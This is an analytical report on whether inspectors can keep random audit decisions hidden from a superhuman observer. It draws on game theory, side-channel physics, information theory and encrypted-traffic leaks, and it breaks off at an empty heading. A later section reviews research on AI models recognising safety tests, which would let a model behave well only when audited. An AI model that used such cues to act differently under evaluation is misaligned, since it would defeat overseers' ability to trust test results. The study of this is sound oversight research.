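# Whether an embodied inspector can hide its audit decisions from a superhuman observer

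## What does it mean for an inspector to leak an audit decision?

Random auditing enforces rules when checking every case is impractical. An inspector examines a few cases chosen at random, punishes the violations it finds, and relies on the risk of an audit to deter everyone else. Tax authorities and restaurant inspectors depend on some version of this, as does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

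The method works only while the audited party cannot tell which audits are coming. An inspector, human or machine, has a body or equipment, a limited budget and a working day, and it starts acting differently once it has decided where to go. An audited party that watches closely enough may be able to infer the decision from those differences. This report calls the audited party the observer and assumes that it draws inferences far better than any human.

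That assumption comes from AI governance, where proposals for checking what companies and states do with large computing clusters rely on inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, rates periodic and surprise visits to data centres as deployable now, though labour-intensive. It also cites a four-level scale of AI auditing, whose designers call the top level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring meant to detect active deception.

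### Why a random audit deters

One inspector covers ten sites, all run by the same company. Every Monday the inspector draws a number from one to ten and audits that site during the week. If the company breaks a rule at a site for a week, it gains g if there is no audit and loses F if the inspector audits the site and finds the violation. With an audit probability of p, the company's average gain from cheating is (1 − p)g − pF, which falls to zero when p reaches g/(g + F). This is the deterrence threshold, the lowest audit probability, as the observer sees it, at which the company doesn't gain on average by cheating. With g = 1 and F = 9, the threshold is 1/10, which is each site's chance of being audited in a given week.

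The words "as the observer sees it" matter because the company decides whether to cheat using its own estimate of the audit probability. Suppose it learns on Monday afternoon that the draw was 3. The inspector still audits one site in ten, but the company now puts the probability of an audit at site 7 at zero, so cheating there is worth 1. A weaker hint does less damage, but it still does some if the audit probability has no margin above the threshold.

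Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) models it with inspections that can miss violations. If an inspection finds a violation only with probability λ, the threshold rises to g/(λ(g + F)). At λ = 0.8, the company in the example must see an audit probability of at least 0.125 to be deterred, so one audit among ten sites is no longer enough. In the paper's version, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and no fixed choice is stable. If the party always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting to save the cost, and the party would then cheat. Both therefore randomise, and some cheating persists.

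An inspector that can bind itself in advance can deter violations. In the model in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), the inspector commits to a "roulette wheel" that decides with known odds whether an inspection takes place, and the audited party then complies for as long as inspections remain. (At exactly the threshold odds, the audited party is indifferent, but it is assumed to comply because the inspector could always raise the odds slightly.) *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the standard survey of the field, treats this kind of leadership by announcement as a natural fit for inspections. The inspector with ten sites is a leader in this sense, and it can publish the one-in-ten odds without harm as long as the outcome of the draw stays secret.

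### Following one audit

Suppose Monday's draw comes up 3. The draw is already a physical event. If a computer makes the draw, it uses power, takes time, makes noise and emits radiation. *Protecting Circuits from Computationally Bounded and Noisy Leakage* (Faust, Rabin and colleagues, 2014) cites attacks on cryptographic devices through each of these side channels, which are physical paths by which a system unintentionally leaks information about what it is doing.

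Preparation comes next and is probably a richer source of leaks. The inspector pulls the file on site 3, books a driver, and packs an instrument that only the machines at site 3 require. All of this can happen far from the company, but some of it may involve a hire firm, a shared calendar or a colleague who talks.

Then the inspector sets out by car and takes the north road. In a remote audit, the equivalent is a request for site 3's logs, which reaches the company's own servers. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspections that the audited party cannot observe, such as those by instruments or remote surveillance, from on-site inspections, which it can observe and take into account when timing its own actions.

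During the examination, the company sees which cabinets the inspector opens and that the inspector is at site 3, and therefore at no other site that week. The audited party learns similar information over time in von Stengel's model, where an inspector spreads a few inspections over many periods and the party counts the visits. After the last visit, the party commits a violation in each remaining period until it reaches the number it intends. With one inspection, three periods and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector's best schedule assigns a probability of one quarter to each of the first two periods and one half to the third.

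The sanction comes too late to give the observer advance warning of the audit that led to it, but the observer can still learn from it. A fine, or the lack of one, shows what the inspector can detect. After each completed audit, the observer can also review everything it recorded that week, knowing what the decision was.

### Predicting the draw and reading it

An observer can learn an inspector's audit decision through prediction, before the draw, or through leakage, after it. If the inspector never works on Fridays, avoids the site it visited last week, or uses a poor random number generator, the observer can predict its choice with better than one-in-ten odds. A better draw can fix this, but it can't prevent leakage, which comes from the consequences of a decision the inspector has already made. To focus on leakage, we assume from here on that no observer, however clever, can predict the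 choice with better than one-in-ten odds before Monday morning.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) make the same distinction in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, for a related theory in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one to hit. Most such models, including those behind systems used at airports, assume the attacker knows the odds but not where the guards are on the day. Xu and colleagues use "leakage" to mean a glimpse of the actual placement.

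A trace is any physical effect of the inspector's activity, such as heat, sound, movement, timing or network traffic. Leakage is the extent to which the distribution of traces reaching the observer depends on the audit decision. Write D for the decision and T for everything the observer picks up. There is no leakage if P(T | D = d) is the same distribution for every d from 1 to 10. By Bayes' rule, the observer's probability for each site then stays at one in ten after seeing T, however intelligent the observer is.

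The number of traces has little to do with it:

- Draw is 3: the van leaves at eight, stops for forty minutes at each of the ten sites, and is back by five.
- Draw is 7: the van leaves at eight, stops for forty minutes at each of the ten sites, and is back by five.

This inspector spends the whole day in plain sight and leaks nothing, provided the company cannot see what happens indoors, which is a strong assumption when the company owns the buildings. An inspector who is invisible except for a desk lamp can still leak a decision. If the lamp burns late on days when the draw is 3, because site 3 has the thickest file, an observer who knows this habit knows the decision on those days.

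Xu and colleagues give a numerical example of the same idea, with four targets and two guards. If the attacker hits target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 when a guard is there and loses 2 when none is; at targets 3 and 4 it gains 2 or loses 1. The attacker's payoffs are the reverse. Guarding each of the first two targets two-thirds of the time and each of the other two one-third of the time makes every attack worth zero on average. Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. If the defender posts its guards in fixed pairs, at 1 and 2 or at 3 and 4, the attacker can infer the whole arrangement, and the defender's average drops to −4/3. Mixing the pairs more thoroughly, with the same coverage of each target, raises it to −8/9. The best the defender can do is −1/3, by always guarding target 1 and randomising only the second guard. Keeping the visible part of its behaviour constant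 makes the attacker's look at target 1 useless, but leaves the defender a third of a point below the zero it averaged when the attacker saw nothing.

### Warning time and concealment time

An observer can learn everything about an audit decision too late to hide a violation. Warning time is the time between when the observer learns of an audit and when the evidence can no longer be altered. Concealment time is the time the observer needs to remove or falsify that evidence. Suppose the company spots the inspector's car at nine, and the inspector has copied the records and sealed the rooms by ten. That hour is enough to correct a false entry, which takes twenty minutes, but not to dismantle an unlicensed machine, which takes two days.

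Health inspectors in Las Vegas often check several restaurants in one casino or shopping mall on a single trip, so the first gets no warning and the others get some, 84 minutes on average. The others need no clever inference to expect a visit, because the inspector is already in the building. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it came first with its results when it came later. When a restaurant came first, inspectors gave it 21% more penalty points and found 31% more "critical" violations, those most directly tied to foodborne illness. The gap was widest for problems that could be fixed quickly. Inspectors found about 26% more lapses of procedure, such as unwashed hands, but only 5% more faults in things like plumbing, refrigeration and pest control, a difference close to zero. Eighty-four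 minutes is long enough to hide a bad habit but too short to hide a broken refrigerator. Makofske tested whether tired inspectors or the order of visits could explain the pattern and found that they did not.

An inspection by appointment is the extreme case of a leaked audit decision. In *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, Makofske (2024) examines Maricopa County, Arizona, where from May 2020 inspectors checked the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call, sometimes arranged in advance. A kitchen that can always clean up before the call has little reason to stay clean between calls, so the harm extends beyond the violations that one inspection misses.

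Even with short warning, a company that learns the draw was 3 can start cheating at site 7, where it has nothing to hide until the next draw. Its success depends on whether it can finish and clean up before the inspector might come. Xu and colleagues assume that an attack is instantaneous, so any glimpse is useful. They contrast this with patrolling games, in which an attack takes time and a guard may arrive during it, so an attacker who knows exactly where the guard is may still not have enough time.

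### Must something always leak?

One view is that an inspector can't avoid leaking its audit decisions. Every audit uses time, energy and attention, an inspector with one body can only be in one place, and resources used at site 3 are not available for site 7. Cryptographers reached a similar position about computers some time ago. Micali and Reyzin's *Physically Observable Cryptography* describes leakage as inherent in the physical execution of any cryptographic algorithm, and Faust and colleagues write that its complete elimination is "nowhere in sight". If that is true of a chip that stays in one place and does one job, it would be surprising if an inspector that travels between sites and keeps a diary did better. The remaining leakage might not matter against a human adversary, but a superhuman one might detect it.

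The opposing view accepts most of this but holds that it doesn't settle the question, because leakage can be too small to use or arrive too late. The best evidence for this view also comes from Faust and colleagues, who show how to rebuild any circuit so that each secret bit becomes a bundle of random bits, and only the parity of the bundle (whether it holds an odd or even number of ones) carries the secret. An eavesdropper can then see every bit in the circuit, each with some chance of error, and gain essentially no advantage over someone who sees only the circuit's ordinary inputs and outputs. The protection depends on those measurement errors, so it holds even if the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power. This is encouraging for an inspector facing a superhuman observer, but the conditions are strict. The errors must be independent from bit to bit, which Faust and colleagues concede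 may fail in practice, and the circuit needs a small component that does not leak at all. The proof also doesn't cover physical signs of an audit, such as a car on the north road. An audit has to become visible at some point, so the hope for an embodied inspector is to keep the decision hidden until the warning time is too short to use, or to have the records fixed before the draw takes place.

Hardly anyone has studied this exact question. Inspection games go back to a model that Melvin Dresher published in 1962 with arms control in mind, and much of the later work concerns nuclear safeguards. Avenhaus and Krieger describe the IAEA's critical times, within which inspectors should detect a diversion, ranging from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. These run from the violation to its discovery, whereas warning time runs from the leak to the securing of the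 evidence. In security games, Xu and colleagues found in 2015 that leakage had received little attention, and their model uses a probability of leakage that experts provide. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) lists a few more games in which the leaked secret is the defender's choice rather than a system input such as a password. None of this work addresses whether a body must leak. Arguments about that have to come from physics and side-channel engineering, and evidence of what real inspectors give away has to come from the record of real inspections.

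## Does physics force every audit decision to leave a trace?

Physics, as well as experience with leaky chips, can support the argument that an inspector must leak information about its decisions. Ordinary light carries away many records of the position of any object it hits, and gravity passes through every wall. Physicists have quantified both effects, but not for inspectors, so it takes some care to apply their results to whether an inspector's random draw came up 3 or 7.

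### How light records where things are

Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated how fast sunlight records the position of a speck of dust. The speck may be in either of two places a tiny distance apart. Light arriving from one direction scatters slightly differently depending on where the speck is. A single photon (a particle of light) carries very little information about which place the speck is in, because the photon's wavelength is much longer than the distance between the two places.

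Many photons together do. Write τ for the time in which the scattered light as a whole starts to tell the two places apart. After a much longer time t, someone who catches a small fraction f of the photons still lacks only about ½e^(−ft/τ) of the information, on a scale where complete ignorance is ln 2, or 0.69. A small fraction is therefore enough, and the rest of the light holds further copies of the same fact. The number of separate copies is

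R ≈ (t/τ) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)],

where δ is the share of the information that each reader can do without. The copies grow in proportion to time, and asking for 99% of the information instead of 90% only halves their number, roughly. For a grain one micrometre across, one microsecond of sunlight produces about 100 million copies.

The one exception is a grain lit equally brightly from every direction, as inside an oven. No redundant copies form there, because light already fills every direction and has no room for new information. Riedel and Zurek call this case "very unnatural", since the Sun and light bulbs shine from somewhere in particular. Their follow-up paper, *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination* (2011), covers the cases in between. A source that fills more of the sky is less able to make copies, but it stops making them only when it fills the whole sky.

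Until recently, physicists had two separate theories of such records. Quantum Darwinism, which Riedel and Zurek used, explains how surroundings copy the present state of an object. The theory of decoherent histories determines which past events leave a record in principle, whether or not anyone could read it. Strasberg (2026) joined the two in *Redundant Records of the Past*. In the combined theory, a past event has redundant records if many separate, small pieces of the surroundings are each enough to identify what happened. Strasberg finds such records in a wider class of models than quantum Darwinism covers, but how common they are in nature is still unknown.

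Records that are individually poor can together reveal an event, provided they are independent. Strasberg compares the readings a record would give under two different events and scores their overlap from 1, if the readings have the same distribution, to 0, if nobody could ever confuse them. Leakage is the same comparison with audit decisions in place of events, so an overlap of 1 means no leakage. For independent records the overlaps multiply, so a thousand records that each score 0.99 have a joint overlap of about 0.00004 and together distinguish the two events almost perfectly. Without independence, extra records may not help. In one of Strasberg's examples, every part of the surroundings correlates closely with the event, but all of them repeat the same imperfect record, so reading more of them adds nothing.

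Once the inspector's van has driven to site 3 in daylight, nobody could collect and destroy every copy of the information that it went there. Those copies record the van's position, so they help the company only if that position depends on the draw. If the van makes the same round of all ten sites every time, it leaves just as many copies, but the company can't learn the draw from them.

### Gravity, which no wall stops

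An inspector can block light with curtains, but nothing can block gravity, as the *Snowmass2021 Cosmic Frontier White Paper* (2022) on future gravitational-wave detectors notes. These detectors sense tiny movements of suspended mirrors, and any mass moving nearby pulls on them slightly. According to *Environmental Noise Challenges for the Einstein Telescope* (2026), a review for a planned European detector, engineers can only measure this disturbance and subtract it from the output, which requires perfect knowledge of the noise around the mirrors.

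A moving person slightly changes the gravitational pull on nearby objects. In *Human gravity-gradient noise in interferometric gravitational-wave detectors*, Thorne and Winstein estimated how much noise this causes in LIGO, a detector with arms 4 km long, by combining force measurements of people walking with Newton's law of gravity. The noise is strongest at the start and end of each transfer of weight from one foot to the other, when the body's motion changes abruptly within about 20 milliseconds. It falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it eightfold. Thorne and Winstein consider their estimate accurate to within a factor of three. They recommend keeping people at least 10 m and vehicles at least 30 m from the mirrors of advanced detectors. A two-tonne car that brakes almost hard enough to skid and stops 30 m from a mirror produces a signal about as large as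 the detector's own noise.

An inspector could avoid much of this gravitational trace by moving gently, because smooth motion produces almost no signal at the frequencies around 10 Hz that worried Thorne and Winstein. *Low-Frequency Terrestrial Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2013) makes the same point about high-frequency detectors, for which it is enough to prevent abrupt changes of speed within about 10 m of the mirrors.

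Atom interferometers, which use lasers to measure how gravity acts on clouds of very cold atoms, are sensitive to slower movements. Carlton and McCabe (2023), in *From RATs to riches*, simulated a year of data from AION-10, an instrument of this type planned for a stairwell at the University of Oxford. People, a lift and passing cars all produced signals orders of magnitude above the detection threshold, and rats weighing a quarter of a kilogram produced signals just above it. A person on the stairs beside the instrument had more effect than the much heavier lift further away. The signals also differed in shape. The lift moved the reading from one steady level to another, a person on the stairs pushed it down and then up, and someone crossing the foyer produced a single bump. An observer with such an instrument in the inspector's building could probably tell whether the inspector had taken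 the stairs or the lift.

The change in gravity caused by an inspector's movement shrinks quickly with distance. An inspector of mass m at a distance r from a sensor exerts a gravitational pull of Gm/r² on it, where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units. If the inspector moves a distance d towards the sensor, the pull grows by about 2Gmd/r³. For an 80 kg inspector who moves 1 m, the increase is 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² at 10 m and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ m/s² at 100 m.

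Superconducting gravimeters, which levitate a hollow sphere in a magnetic field, are among the quietest. *A network of precision gravimeters as a detector of matter* (2019) gives their specified noise as better than 10⁻⁹ m/s² per √Hz. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) reports about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the same units for a quantum gravimeter that ran in the field for a month. Averaging for t seconds reduces the noise to roughly the quoted figure divided by √t. The table uses this relation to show how long each instrument must average before its noise is as small as the effect of the inspector's 1 m movement.

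| Distance to the inspector | Change in acceleration (m/s²) | Superconducting gravimeter | Quantum gravimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.4 hours | 160 years |
| 30 m | 4.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 74 days | 110,000 years |
| 100 m | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 280 years | 160 million years |

Even these times are too favourable to the observer. The noise figure for the superconducting instrument applies only to changes that take between about 2 and 17 minutes. Over longer periods, as *Terrestrial Gravity Fluctuations* (2015) explains, the shifting atmosphere typically dominates the reading. Over much shorter periods, ground shaking drowns out changes in gravity, and a gravimeter in effect becomes a seismometer. With a sensor 10 m away, an observer would probably find footsteps easier to detect than changes in gravity. Other moving masses also affect the reading. A 1,500 kg car that moves 1 m towards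 the sensor from 27 m away changes it as much as the inspector does from 10 m.

The observer could build better instruments. Carlton and McCabe put the sensitivity of 10-metre atom interferometers at around 10⁻¹² of the Earth's gravity, which is about the size of the signal from the inspector's movement at 10 m. But the signal falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. Extra sensors help even less. Averaging their readings reduces noise only by the square root of their number, so reaching ten times as far would take a million of them.

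A larger movement is easier to detect. An inspector who leaves the building removes their whole gravitational pull, Gm/r², but at 100 m that is only 5 × 10⁻¹³ m/s², and the superconducting gravimeter would need about 40 days to detect the change. Gravity is good evidence that a moving body always leaves a trace, but that trace is nearly useless to an observer outside the building.

### From a trace to a leaked decision

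An inspector can make a decision before its body moves, but there is an argument that even this decision must eventually release heat. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An inspector that reuses its memory must at some point erase Monday's draw, which releases some heat into its surroundings.

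Erasing one of ten equally likely numbers releases at least kT ln 10 of heat, about 10⁻²⁰ joules, whichever number the inspector drew. An observer with a perfect thermometer could therefore learn that the inspector had erased a number without learning which one. The inspector can also delay the erasure until the audit is over, because the principle requires heat to be released for erasing the number but not for drawing it.

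Real circuits release far more heat than this minimum, and the excess may well depend on the number. But that dependence comes from the circuit's design, and a better design, such as that of Faust and colleagues, can reduce it.

Even a physical difference that depends on the draw may never reach the observer. Quantum mechanics keeps two different states of a closed system different for all time, so in principle the difference between drawing a 3 and drawing a 7 survives somewhere in the universe. But when light from the inspector's desk lamp hits a wall and turns into heat, any record it held spreads over the motion of countless atoms. Similarly, Riedel and Zurek note that air molecules that bounce off an object go on to interact strongly with one another, which can scramble the record until no accessible part of the air contains it.

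Even a large object that spends its life in daylight can leave records that nobody can recover. Sunlight that scattered off a *Tyrannosaurus rex* and escaped into space is now more than 60 million light-years from Earth, and nobody can catch up with it. Bones are easier to recover, but Strasberg cites an estimate that people have found fossils of only between one in 16,000 and one in 80 million of these animals.

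Strasberg also doubts whether anyone could read the records in the dust calculation. The calculation applies to objects and distances much smaller than the wavelength of light, where the information is in tiny shifts in the light's phase that no human eye could detect. (For objects wider than about a hair, ordinary optics puts the position into the light in a form people can see.) The difficulty of detecting phase shifts is less reassuring against a superhuman observer, which may have instruments that measure them, though it would still need to have those instruments in the right place when the light went by.

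### How quickly can a leak arrive?

A trace takes time to reach the observer, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 m in a microsecond. Suppose a machine inspector in the server hall at site 3 makes its draw and, within a microsecond, finishes copying the memory it will check. An observer 300 m away, however intelligent, cannot learn of the draw in time to change what the inspector copies.

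This guarantee is absolute, but it holds only if all of the observer's sensors and controls are at least 300 m away. The company owns the servers, so a monitoring program could be running on a machine 3 m from the inspector and could detect the decision in 10 nanoseconds. Whether the program could do anything useful in the remaining 990 nanoseconds depends on the concealment time.

The speed of light also does not protect an inspector that decides in one place and audits in another, because a leak can travel at least as fast as the audit request, and may well travel faster. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in air, so over 3 km a radio signal would arrive 5 microseconds before a request sent by fibre. The limit is irrelevant for an inspector who has to drive for an hour to reach site 3.

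In the server hall example, if nobody can predict the draw, no trace of its outcome exists beforehand. An inspector that acts immediately after the draw therefore leaves the observer almost no time to use a leak, and no known physical law requires a longer wait. The wait comes from drivers, paperwork and travel, some of which an inspector may be able to rearrange.

### Is there a minimum?

An audit is too large an act to plausibly leak nothing forever. The inspector eventually opens a cabinet at site 3, in the company's own building and probably under its lights. Even before that, ten different draws would leave identical traces only by a remarkable coincidence, because the draws differ physically and nearly everything interacts a little with its surroundings.

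However, a law of physics would make random audits fail only if it set a minimum difference that must reach the observer while there is still time to act on it. None of the effects described here sets such a minimum. The rate at which light makes copies depends on the illumination, and light that never leaves a closed room may be useless to anyone outside. Landauer's minimum is the same for every draw. How much an inspector leaks before it acts depends on its construction and habits, on how well its walls and equipment contain the traces, and on how much the observer can extract from noisy data.

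The gravitational signal has no minimum size either, since it shrinks with the mass that moves and the distance it moves. Suppose that, until the inspector sets out, a 3 and a 7 differ only in the position of a one-gram slip of paper, which lies a centimetre further to the left for a 7. At 10 m, the difference in pull is at most one eight-millionth of the change when the inspector moves 1 m. The superconducting gravimeter would have to average for about 18 billion years to detect that difference, which is longer than the age of the universe.

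## How much more can a superhuman observer read from the same traces?

A more intelligent observer can make better guesses from the same traces, but only up to a limit set by the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. If an observer has only a signal to go on, no amount of filtering, averaging or analysis can increase the information the signal carries about its source.

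Let D again be the audit decision and T everything the observer picks up, and let G be the observer's guess. The guess depends on the decision only through the traces, so the three form a chain, D → T → G. Mutual information, written I(D; T), measures in bits how much the traces reduce the observer's uncertainty about the decision. The inequality is then

I(D; G) ≤ I(D; T).

An observer that knows a lot about physics or the inspector's habits interprets T better. The chain still holds, because nothing the observer knew before Monday depends on Monday's draw.

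Suppose the company already knows that the draw was either 3 or 7, with equal chances, and has one vibration sensor outside the inspector's office. After a 3, the sensor reads "high" 60% of the time and "low" 40% of the time, and after a 7 the reverse. The obvious rule is to guess 3 on a high reading and 7 on a low one, which is right 60% of the time. To look for a better rule, let a be the probability that the observer guesses 3 after a high reading, and b the probability that it guesses 3 after a low one. Its chance of being right is

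½[0.6a + 0.4b] + ½[0.4(1 − a) + 0.6(1 − b)] = 0.5 + 0.1(a − b).

Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, this never exceeds 0.6. A superintelligence does no better here than a person following the obvious rule. The reading provides 0.029 bits of the 1 bit needed to settle the question.

When all ten sites are possible, identifying the right one takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Fano's inequality converts a shortage of bits into a limit on success. If the observer names the wrong site with probability e, then

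H(e) + e log₂ 9 ≥ log₂ 10 − I(D; T),

where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If the traces carry half a bit, no observer can name the right site more than 42% of the time. That is still four times the 10% it would manage with no traces at all.

The limit applies to all the traces together. If the vibration sensor gave 101 readings after the same draw, with independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

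Most observers fall short of the limit. An observer needs unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of how probable each trace is after each draw to be sure of reaching it. A superhuman observer can therefore outdo a human one by at most the difference between the limit and what people already manage. People already reach the limit for one sensor with two possible readings, but nobody can calculate it for an office full of people, vehicles and computers. An inspector there would have to judge the limit from what people have extracted from similar traces in the past.

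### What encrypted traffic gives away

People have often underestimated how much information a signal contains, whether it came from the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, or from an encrypted internet connection. Most AI chatbots send an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but not the size of each chunk of data or when it arrives. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone who sees only these sizes and times can tell what a conversation is about.

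They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They asked 28 commercial language models each version 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations, and tested them on 20 versions the classifiers had not seen.

The score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering) and recall (the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and 71% even for the most resistant model.

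Conversations on a sensitive topic would be much rarer in real traffic than in the experiment, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a stream with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. In this projection, the classifier can find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models, and half of them for only eight. They acknowledge that these figures extrapolate far from the test data.

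How much leaked, and by which route, depended on how each company had built its service. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from times alone. For Microsoft's version of GPT-4.1 nano, the same type scored 82% from sizes and 85% from times. Random behaviour hides a secret only if it masks the features that depend on the secret. When McDonald and Bar Or varied how randomly GPT-4o chose its words, they found no significant effect on the classifier's score.

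McDonald and Bar Or describe four earlier discoveries of this kind, three of which exploit features that make answers arrive sooner. Weiss and colleagues reconstructed plausible answers from the lengths of successive word fragments, which chatbots sent as soon as they were ready. Carlini and Nasr found a leak in techniques that produce easy fragments faster, and Zheng and colleagues found one in a shared store of users' recent requests. Zhang and colleagues inferred the language of a translation from the total time it took, because some languages need more fragments than others. An inspector who keeps a desk lamp on late while working on site 3's file has much the same problem, because an observer can see how long the work takes.

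After McDonald and Bar Or reported the leak, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each chunk. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. By the data-processing inequality, noise that doesn't depend on the topic can't add to the information that reaches an eavesdropper. McDonald and Bar Or think the padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. But a classifier's score gives only a minimum for how much information remains in the traffic, and a better classifier might find more.

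Some inspectors would be exposed to this leak. If only site 3 has a certain type of machine and an inspector asks a cloud-based chatbot how to examine it, an observer who can identify the topic of the encrypted traffic can infer that the inspector has chosen to audit site 3.

### AI systems that recognise a test

An AI model in a safety test is being audited, and to behave well only during tests, it would need to tell them from ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by showing a model transcripts and asking which ones come from tests. The score is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

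Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that scores in that study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on a newer set of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each big company's newest model scored highest among its own, with scores rising across releases from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and 0.76 to 0.87 for Google.

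Earlier work missed part of this ability because it asked every model the same five questions. The questions are about each transcript, such as whether the model's output will go to a user or to an evaluator. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model separately and found that a fixed set can understate a model's score by as much as 0.08.

Some of what the models respond to has nothing to do with tests, however. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real transcripts, all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in the ratings, mainly through its writing style. The effect remained even when the judging model rewrote the last nine messages of a conversation.

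Li and colleagues ask models about tests directly, so they treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. This holds only if the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. Researchers can avoid asking by looking inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on six models whose internal workings are accessible. In all six, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7.

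More recent evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the findings on evaluation awareness. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of awareness, according to the system card that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes its approach.

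A figure like 41.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects a test during ordinary use. If that rate were also 41.1%, the model's suspicions would not help distinguish tests from real use. The transcript scores don't have this problem because they compare the two.

These results apply only partly to an inspector. A test transcript may contain thousands of words invented for the test, all of which the model can read. A warm office or a van that leaves ten minutes late provides much less information, and a model that scores 0.89 on transcripts may be poor at interpreting such physical cues. Test designers also have a harder task than the inspector with ten sites, because they must make an invented situation look real, while the inspector has to make real preparations for site 3 look like real preparations for site 7.

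Newer models infer more from the same transcripts, and this trend probably applies to the inspector's case better than the scores do. Traces from which today's models can infer nothing may therefore be informative to later ones.

### How much can intelligence get from very little data?

Writers on AI risk have long debated how much a superintelligence could infer from a few observations. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to change in brightness, and telescopes record every change. The changes form a binary message that arrives at one bit per second and begins an approximate repeat after 16,384 bits. People use small regularities, such as how many bits differ between one group of 32 and the next, to start working out how the senders laid out the data.

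Yudkowsky then makes a much stronger claim. If a superintelligence reasoned perfectly from evidence and watched a falling apple through a webcam, by the third frame it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though perhaps not its favourite. The blogger titotal wrote a reply about whether a superintelligence could do this.

One objection is that Newton's theory explains the same frames more simply. It takes far fewer symbols to write down and doesn't require space and time to curve, so a reasoner that prefers simple explanations has little reason to look further. A possible answer is that general relativity follows fairly naturally from quantum theory, so a reasoner that already knew enough physics would think of it anyway.

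No amount of thought about the three frames can show whether Newton's or Einstein's theory is right, because both predict the same pixels. At 30 frames per second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple falls about 2 cm. Einstein's correction to Newton at the Earth's surface is less than one part in a billion, which over 2 cm is less than the width of an atom. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is about the hypotheses a reasoner would consider, not the ones it could confirm.

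A superhuman observer may think of explanations for a trace that would never occur to a human, for example that the office uses more water on days when the inspector prepares for a distant site. But if drawing a 3 leaves the same traces as drawing a 7, no hypothesis about the inspector's habits will reveal which it drew. The inspector's main disadvantage is that its secret is so small. The draw contains only 3.3 bits, while a single webcam frame contains millions, so the observer can succeed even if almost nothing it records depends on the draw.

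*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos also limits what intelligence can do. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions grow until they determine the outcome. Quantum effects prevent anyone from measuring those conditions perfectly, so it concludes that some important facts about the future are unknowable at any level of intelligence.

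A second article by the group, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, gives a worked example. Each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5¹², or about 240 million, enough to turn an atom-sized error into a disk-sized one. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would allow someone to predict only about four more bounces.

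*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that these limits are real but argues that they would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that an agent that can control outcomes needs to forecast them less.

If an inspector picks a site by throwing dice that bounce often enough, chaos prevents any observer from predicting the result. Once the dice have landed, chaos no longer protects the inspector, and the observer can act, as the commenter advised. For instance, it could invite the inspector to a meeting on Wednesday and see whether the inspector is free.

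### What past audits teach the observer

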